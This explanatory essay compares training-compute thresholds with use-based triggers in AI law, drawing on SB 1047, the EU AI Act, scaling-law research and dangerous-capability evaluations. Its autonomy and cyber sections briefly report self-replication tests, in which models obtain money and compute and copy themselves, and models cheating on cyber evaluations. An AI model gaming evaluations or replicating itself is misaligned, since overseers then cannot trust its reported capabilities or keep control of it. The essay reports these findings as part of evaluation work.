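# Training compute and deployment context as measures of AI risk

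## Two ways to decide which AI systems a law covers

A law on artificial intelligence can cover a model because of how much computation went into training it, or a system because of what people use it for, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. Training is the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers on large quantities of data until the model performs well. In 2024, American state legislatures passed a bill of each kind. California's SB 1047 would have covered the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Colorado enacted SB 24-205, which covers AI used in important decisions about people.

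The choice matters most for catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage (the exact definition varies by law). Lawsuits are a poor remedy for harm of that size. A legislature that wants to prevent it has to specify which developers must take precautions without knowing which model, if any, will cause it. A law's trigger is the fact that brings a model, system or company under the law.

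### Why every trigger is a proxy

The term "artificial intelligence" works badly as a trigger for regulation, though it is the obvious choice. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) compared the common definitions of AI with the requirements that European and American law place on legal definitions, and found that they fail the most important ones. Many of the definitions depend on whether a machine achieves goals. They therefore include a game-playing program, which needs no regulation, but arguably exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, which needs a good deal. Schuett calls these errors over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness. In a law about dangerous models, the first is a false alarm, where the trigger catches a harmless model, and the second is a miss, where it leaves out a dangerous one.

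Schuett also wants a definition to be precise and easy to apply using information people normally have. That pushes legislatures towards proxies, which are easily measured things that stand in for something hard to measure, in this case risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, gives two examples from other fields: American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. A bank just above the threshold is not much riskier than one just below it, because risk rises gradually, but the law still needs a cutoff.

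Timing also limits which measure a law can use. A developer can estimate computation before training starts but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The developer learns how many people use the model, and for what, even later. A rule about how to train a model therefore cannot depend on facts that emerge after release.

A trigger also differs from a standard, which defines what counts as safe enough. The trigger only determines who has to do something, such as run tests or file a report. The $250 billion line, for example, doesn't determine whether a bank is sound. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute should serve only as a trigger, or "initial filter." Developers of models above the line would report and test, and the test results would determine which safeguards a model needs. More generally, they argue that cruder proxies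 should carry lighter and less final consequences.

When a law uses training compute only as a filter to decide which models get tested, its two kinds of error have very different consequences. After a false alarm, the developer pays for tests that find nothing, and the matter can end there. If the filter misses a dangerous model, no test follows that might correct the mistake. Such a law can therefore tolerate a fair number of false alarms, and its misses deserve most of the attention.

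### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on decimal numbers such as an addition or a multiplication. This total is easy to confuse with speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a report from September 2024, mistakenly gave the American threshold as a number of operations per second.

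Heim and Koessler use the example of one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at full speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros, would take one chip about 530,000 weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips a whole year. In practice it would take more, because chips in a large cluster do not run at full speed.

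The argument for using training compute to measure risk rests on three correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error at the task it trains on, such as predicting the next word of a text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities. Greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse purposes and because they rely on it more heavily. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but they consider none of these correlations perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Its appeal is largely practical. The figure is easy to calculate, a developer knows it roughly from its own plans, the company that rents out the chips can check it, and only a well-funded developer can reach a high value.

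### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February of that year. The bill defined a "covered model" as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered some modified versions of such models. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using an assumption about rental prices that they call rather optimistic, and they cite evidence that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A developer could thus have exceeded the compute threshold without exceeding the cost threshold, and this would have become easier each year.

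Under the bill, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year from 2027, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover smaller models, the bill would still have excluded any that cost less than the cost threshold to train.

The relevant harm was "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

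Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. Yearly outside audits would have started in 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

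SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing or using a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would not have banned any model for its size alone. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, one of the critics ABC News quoted, asked what would happen if a model turned out to need 10^26 FLOP to cure cancer. The bill would have required that model's developer to test it, guard it and submit to audits, which is a real burden, but would then have allowed its release unless the risk was unreasonable.

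Both houses passed the final text at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. At that point no publicly available model met the threshold. Wiener saw this as an advantage because the threshold excluded models that developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities, so the burden would fall on the next generation of models.

Colorado's SB 24-205 used a different trigger, the consequential decision, meaning one that significantly affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, health care or a similar good. Holland & Knight (2026) call the act the first US law with broad duties for developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. It never took effect, because Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law, SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026) point out that the new law still covers the use of AI in consequential decisions.

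### Where 10^26 came from

Both numbers in Wiener's bill, SB 1047, had appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper published in July 2023, a year before the bill passed. The paper's appendix considers how a regulator might define models that could have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm. It acknowledges that no rigorous method exists for telling in advance which planned models will have them, and it makes no definite recommendation. As one simple option, it offers a threshold of, "for example", 10^26 FLOP, and a footnote estimates that this much computation would cost nearly $100 million or more. Neither number marks a point at which anyone had observed danger to begin, and no model of the time seemed to have such capabilities.

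Three months later the figure entered government policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they would protect the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary defined better technical conditions.

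SB 1047 borrowed wording from the order, including the figures for network speed and capacity in its definition of a large computing cluster. The order's compute threshold triggered reporting, but in SB 1047 it triggered audits, penalties and a possible ban on release. That is a lot to base on a provisional figure, even one backed by a separate standard. The bill also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models.

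President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Six months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described 10^26 FLOP as "a standard for additional scrutiny".

The European Union's AI Act uses both kinds of trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and a separate chapter covers high-risk systems according to their use. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. According to Heim and Koessler, the European threshold already covered several existing models in July 2024, probably including GPT-4, while no developer had officially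 reported a model above the American one.

### The veto message

SB 1047 used cost and computation to decide which developers had to evaluate their models' actual risks. Newsom (2024) instead framed the debate as a choice between a threshold of cost and computation and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". This framing confuses which developers a law covers with what it requires of them. Evaluating every model regardless of size would require every start-up and university laboratory to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, unless the law exempted them on some other basis.

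Newsom made two separate claims against the bill. The first is that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models it covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This is an empirical prediction that the law would miss dangerous models, though Newsom named no such model. If the prediction is right, it is a reason to reject a single high compute threshold, but it does not by itself favour a law based on use. A legislature could also respond with a lower threshold, a special threshold for biology like the one in the revoked order, or a trigger that depends on test results.

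The other claim is that the bill ignored whether people used a system in "high-risk environments", for "critical decision-making" or with "sensitive data". This is a complaint about deployment context, which includes the sector, the decision, the users, and the tools and safeguards around a system. Newsom added that the bill would burden even basic functions if a large system performed them, which is a complaint about false alarms.

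The first claim could be true even if the remedy in the second is wrong. Someone who uses a small model to design a pathogen is not making a decision about anybody's job or loan, and may not work in any sector that a use-based law lists. "High-risk environments" is the more promising phrase for catastrophic risk, since it could include a power grid or a weapons laboratory. "Critical decision-making" and "sensitive data" fit discrimination and privacy better than the harms that SB 1047 defined.

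Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and announced that several academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would lead an analysis of the leading models' risks, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took a position between the governor's and the bill's. It recommends that legislatures not use training compute alone, and says that if they use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first screen. The report favours thresholds that match a law's purpose, such as test results for a law aimed at misuse, though it acknowledges that trustworthy tests and data on real-world impact are still hard to get. California enacted a narrower law on large models, SB 53, in 2025.

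### What the evidence has to settle

Whether the bill or the veto had the stronger case depends on three questions that neither document provides the facts to answer. The first is whether training compute tracks danger, which requires evidence on whether compute predicts general ability and whether general ability brings the particular abilities that could contribute to mass harm. The second is whether a fixed threshold chosen in 2023 still tracks danger as training methods improve, models learn from other models' outputs, and developers spend more of their computation after the first stage of training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already treats the compute of that first stage as a good example of "how a proxy can go wrong". The third is whether the setting in which a system is used is a better measure of risk, for catastrophic harm as well as for unfair decisions about jobs and loans.

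## How well training compute predicts general ability

Legislatures have reason to examine models that do well at many kinds of task, and a training compute threshold is meant to identify those models in advance. Compute reliably predicts which of two models is more capable overall when one was trained with a hundred times as much as the other, but it predicts poorly when one model is just above a legal threshold and the other just below it.

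### Estimating training compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments of the training text). For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then roughly twice that work to correct the parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations.

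Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the model's 405 billion parameters and by the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

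DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only a selected 37 billion or so to process each token, so N should include only these active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model well above the European threshold.

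Heim and Koessler recommend a standard method of counting compute but do not think its details are critical, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error by a factor of two equals six months of growth. The mistake with DeepSeek-V3 is a factor of 18, or about two years of growth, so a statute should at least specify which parameters count.

A measure of training compute should also specify which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total compute. The largest addition they knew of was 14 per cent, excluding a small robotics model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests counting the later stages too. The choice matters more now that developers use more compute in those stages.

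### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to what went into training it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and researchers estimate the values of the other letters from the training runs.

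E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited training text. It is above zero because no model can always predict how a sentence will continue. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If a were one third, a developer would need eight times as many parameters to halve the size term and 64 times as many to quarter it. Returns diminish, but regularly enough that a developer can forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of small ones.

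The formula contains N and D separately, so two models with the same training compute can have different losses. If a developer uses the compute to train a larger model on less text, the data term stays large. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, using about the same compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text.

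The constants in a scaling law are also estimated for one training recipe, and they change with data quality and model design. A scaling law is therefore strong evidence of what one developer will gain by using more compute with the same recipe. It is much weaker evidence for comparing two developers with different recipes, which is the comparison needed for a compute threshold.

The formula also doesn't predict skill at a given task. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and very few of those tokens concern, say, organic chemistry. A small, smooth improvement can also look like a sudden one. Suppose a calculation has ten steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the calculation correctly in about 11 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will do so in about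 60 per cent. Heim and Koessler acknowledge such apparent jumps. They also mention "inverse scaling", where larger models do worse at a task, although on some of these tasks even larger models improved again.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, nonetheless argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures for 13 models with the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures to calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

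If compute grew steadily and a single scaling law held, loss would fall more and more slowly. So either compute rose unusually fast, or the training recipe improved, or both. METR's chart plots loss against release date, so it cannot separate these explanations. If better recipes account for much of the change, then the relationship between compute and loss has shifted, even though it is the firmest link in the chain from compute to risk.

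### Training compute and benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is the main reason to speak of general ability. The research institute Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

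*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) turned this common factor into a single score, using 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It places model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

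Each tenfold increase in training compute raises the ability scores by roughly the same amount, even though the method doesn't use compute to calculate them. Ho and colleagues estimated this amount from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. It averaged about 0.4 units on their original scale, on which GPT-5 scores about one unit higher than GPT-4.

The gain varies considerably around that average, even among one company's models. Ten times the compute added about 0.28 units in one Llama generation and about 0.46 in another. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, and at the average slope, a developer could close that gap with little more than three times the compute.

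Individual benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that most models below 10^24 FLOP barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above that point, scores rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, which is also the average gain to expect between the European and Californian thresholds. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Both trends leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no estimate of their compute.

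In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute, developer and release period together explained 53 per cent of the variation in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute alone explained 32 per cent, or 45 per cent among the 122 models from ten major developers.

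The 32 per cent probably understates the role of compute. Many of the models are modified versions of the same base models. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data has 770 entries, which come from 211 base models. The method assigns the same compute to every version of a base model, so compute cannot explain any difference between those versions.

Across the whole sample, a tenfold increase in compute would take a model from a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The gain was smaller for models that already used a lot of compute. Among major developers, the same increase would take a model below the median from 50 to about 75 per cent, and one above the median from 50 to only about 61. Legislatures set thresholds at the top of the range, where extra compute apparently raises scores the least. But poor data may explain part of this drop in gains. Mertens and colleagues took their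 compute figures for many closed models from an outside website's estimates, and errors in such estimates make a relationship look weaker than it is. A regulator would not have this problem, because the developer would have to supply the real figure.

The paper claims that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance among frontier models, the best of their time. It bases this figure on a breakdown of the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B from 2023 and GPT-4.5 from 2025, whose estimated compute differed by a factor of about 5,000. The score rose from 30 per cent for the first to 85 per cent for the second, a smaller rise than compute alone would have predicted. This is good evidence about why the best model of 2025 beat the best model of 2023, but it gives little indication of whether compute can rank leading models released in the same year.

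The spread between models matters more for that purpose. After controlling for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient on MMLU-Pro as models at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5. The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of only ten. At the 41-fold spread, an inefficient model trained with 10^26 FLOP would score no higher than an efficient one from the same company trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

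Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, obtained a steadier relationship by estimating a ceiling at each level of compute rather than an average score. The ceiling is the score that 98 per cent of models with that much compute do not exceed. The study covered about 7,000 model versions, most of them open-weight, and six benchmarks. At 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling was 54 per cent on MATH Level 5 and 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

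They then fitted the ceilings to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. Models fresh from pre-training followed a much less regular pattern, and those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. Compute apparently predicts what a model can do after further training better than what it can do at first.

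A ceiling is also closer to what a legislature needs if it worries mainly about missing capable models, because it indicates how able the best model below the threshold could be. But it reflects only the recipes developers have used so far, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise it. They also broke the benchmark scores down into underlying factors. Three accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation, and only one of them clearly rose with compute.

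### Why compute sorts models poorly near a threshold

The strength of a correlation depends on the range of the data as well as on how close the relationship is. In its comparison of benchmarks, Epoch AI gives the example of METR's tests of how long a task AI models can complete, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order, so the correlations with other benchmarks are high. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 may rank some of them differently from other benchmarks, even if it measures much the same thing.

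The same applies to compute, and the 41-fold spread in efficiency allows a rough calculation. If efficiency followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and developers had trained models at every level of compute from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP, compute would explain about 88 per cent of the variation in ability. Among only the models between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a band around the Californian threshold, compute would explain only about 17 per cent, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

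On the same assumptions, a model trained with twice the compute of another has a 37 per cent chance of being the less able of the two. The chance falls to 13 per cent with ten times the compute, and to about 1 per cent with a hundred times. A legal threshold based on compute will therefore separate a leading company's main model from a university's experiment almost without error, but it will be not much better than chance at identifying the more able of two competing models that fall just either side of it.

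The reliability of these percentages depends on the 41-fold spread used to calculate them. That spread includes small and specialised models, and flagship models may differ less. But it excludes differences between developers and between release periods, and anyone setting a real threshold has to account for both.

A legislature can compensate for differences in efficiency by setting the threshold below the level that worries it. On these figures, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs about a sixth of the compute that a typical model needs for the same ability. If the legislature is worried about the ability typical of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at 10^25 would catch this more efficient model, which a threshold at 10^26 would miss. The lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if crossing it only leads to a round of tests.

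### The case for compute and Hooker's objection

Heim and Koessler argue that because a developer knows a model's compute from the training plan, a law can require precautions, such as strong security against theft, while training is still under way. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Tests of a model's abilities measure risk more closely, but a developer might lower the model's score on a particular test to escape regulation without making the model much less able.

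Heim and Koessler think developers give up more by evading a compute threshold. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold gets a less capable model, and usually a less risky one.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the opposing case in a July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she headed the research lab of Cohere, which sells language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the essay for policymakers. Its central claim is that the relationship between compute and ability is too uncertain and changeable to support a threshold. Developers can improve a model by removing duplicates from its data, fine-tuning it or changing its design, without a matching increase in compute. As evidence, Cohere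 lists small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM (176 billion).

These examples compare parameter counts, but the compute formula also includes the number of training tokens. Falcon 180B has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but its training data had 3.5 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for Llama. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM used only 366 billion tokens, which gives about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half of Llama's total. A small model that beats BLOOM may well have used more compute. By this calculation, all of these models except Aya, whose total is harder to reconstruct, also fall clearly below both thresholds, so they are poor evidence that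 a law would fail to cover a leading model.

Later data support Hooker's prediction well for mathematics but much less well for broad knowledge. Zhang and colleagues estimated how the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters moved between the earliest and latest models in their 2022–2026 data. On MATH Level 5 it rose from 3 to 94 per cent, so small models can now solve nearly all of that benchmark's problems. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to only 52 per cent, and larger models kept a clear lead. The advantage of size at the ceiling grew over time on both tests. This comparison, too, uses parameters rather than compute.

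The claim that compute is hard to avoid is also in doubt. It holds for a fixed training recipe, but developers often change their recipes. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it applied much more post-training to a smaller model.

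On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. At their average slope, a developer would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to gain that difference through compute alone. Some of GPT-5's lead comes from the computation it uses to reason about each question, which training compute doesn't include. OpenAI acted under commercial pressure, not to escape a law, and Heim and Koessler distinguish such ordinary progress from deliberate avoidance. A regulator would still have received a lower training compute figure for GPT-5, the more able model. This would cause a compute threshold to miss GPT-5 only if the threshold lay between the two models' figures.

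Heim and Koessler can accept most of this, since they use compute only to separate the few models worth testing from thousands of others. Compute does that well when models differ in it by a factor of a hundred. Hooker's objection is stronger against a law like SB 1047, which would have attached audits and penalties to the same threshold, because it then matters a great deal which of two similar models exceeds it.

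The evidence on either side is least certain for the newest models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability, according to Epoch AI. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on the computation these models use while reasoning. When they added ten of them as a check, compute remained the largest single cause of progress at the frontier but accounted for a smaller share of it.

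## Whether general ability brings dangerous ability

A model that is good at science questions and programming helps with an attack only if those skills transfer to the steps involved. A compute threshold depends on this transfer, because compute predicts general ability and legislatures worry about particular abilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute. They also think capabilities are easier to measure than risk, since risk estimates are still highly unreliable.

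### Biology

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent. The best models of 2022 scored roughly 23 per cent (40 per cent below that baseline), and the best of 2025 scored roughly 61 per cent (60 per cent above it).

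AISI also tested whether models could help with practical laboratory work, which takes more than knowledge of biology. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models about 83 per cent. AISI also graded the laboratory procedures that models wrote out of ten, with a score below five meaning that an essential part was missing. Models first produced workable procedures in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. The same models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the right pieces but often joined them in the wrong order.

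*How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a similar pattern. SecureBio gave three practical tasks to AI agents, which can write and run code, and compared their results with those of biologists who had doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. Every agent beat the median biologist on all three tasks. The agents did best where a task followed a well-documented procedure, and their results were more mixed where it required biological creativity.

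### Cyberattack

AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of the tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience. Two years later they completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could finish at least one task meant for an expert with more than ten years' experience.

These tasks are short and self-contained, but a real intrusion has many stages. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must work through step by step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts, and a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the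 first range in three of ten attempts.

The networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them, so the results don't show how it would fare against a well-guarded target. The shorter tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert more than eight hours. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to treat high scores with care.

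### Autonomous action

SB 1047 also covered harm from a model acting with little human oversight. The basic skill this requires is finishing a long task alone. According to AISI, the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, but by mid-2025 the best models completed over 40 per cent of them.

AISI tests directly for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. On 11 simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves and continuing to run. A model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing, so a high average on separate tasks overstates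 its chance of replicating itself. AISI had not seen any model attempt self-replication unprompted.

Another concern is that models will speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this is already happening. METR saw internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions well. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain.

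### Does danger follow general ability or compute?

All of these scores rose over the same years as general ability, training compute and spending on AI, so the rise alone cannot show which of those three matters. Comparing models released at about the same time is more useful.

Open-weight models seem to trail closed models by a similar margin in general ability and in cyber ability. AISI's *Trends Report* cites outside data that put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models in general performance. When AISI tested cyber skills in mid-2026, it found two recent open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The pace of progress is also similar. From late 2024 until Mythos Preview, the length of cyber task that leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, and AISI calculates from METR's data that the figure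 for ordinary software tasks was 4.2 months. This is unsurprising, because a programmer who finds a flaw in order to repair it has already done much of the work needed to exploit it.

The evidence for a link to compute is thinner, partly because AISI does not break its results down by compute. The blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares estimates of training compute with METR's task lengths, and finds that models with ten times the compute could complete tasks about five times as long. But newer models also had better training methods, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks.

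In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI graded its models' dangerous capabilities as Low, Medium, High or Critical. It rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats, and both o1 and GPT-4.5 Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5. It has no figure for o1, a reasoning model probably built on something like GPT-4o, but thinks the added reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. On these estimates, o1 reached the same grade as GPT-4.5 with about a third less training compute.

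General ability fits the grades better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models' loss with the company's own index of general capability. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. GPT-4o, which scored lowest, is the one OpenAI rated Low, while compute and loss would both have singled out GPT-4.5. Three models and a four-grade scale cannot prove much, but the models all came from the same developer in less than a year.

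Greater general ability does not in itself make a model better protected against misuse. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attempts to draw out harmful answers, and ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. In the biology tests of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the most capable models often had lower safety scores, and a model's hazardous knowledge seemed unrelated to its tendency to refuse. A more capable model is therefore more dangerous by default, and the developer's efforts determine how much of that danger reaches the public.

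### Developers' danger classes and training compute

Anthropic and OpenAI also place their own models in danger classes that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and High in cybersecurity if it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. The table lists some early classifications.

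| Model | Release | Developer's class | Estimated training compute | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI, labelled speculative |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High (biology) | Undisclosed | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | Undisclosed | None found |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High (biology) | Undisclosed, but less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI |
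| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | Undisclosed | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | Undisclosed | None found |
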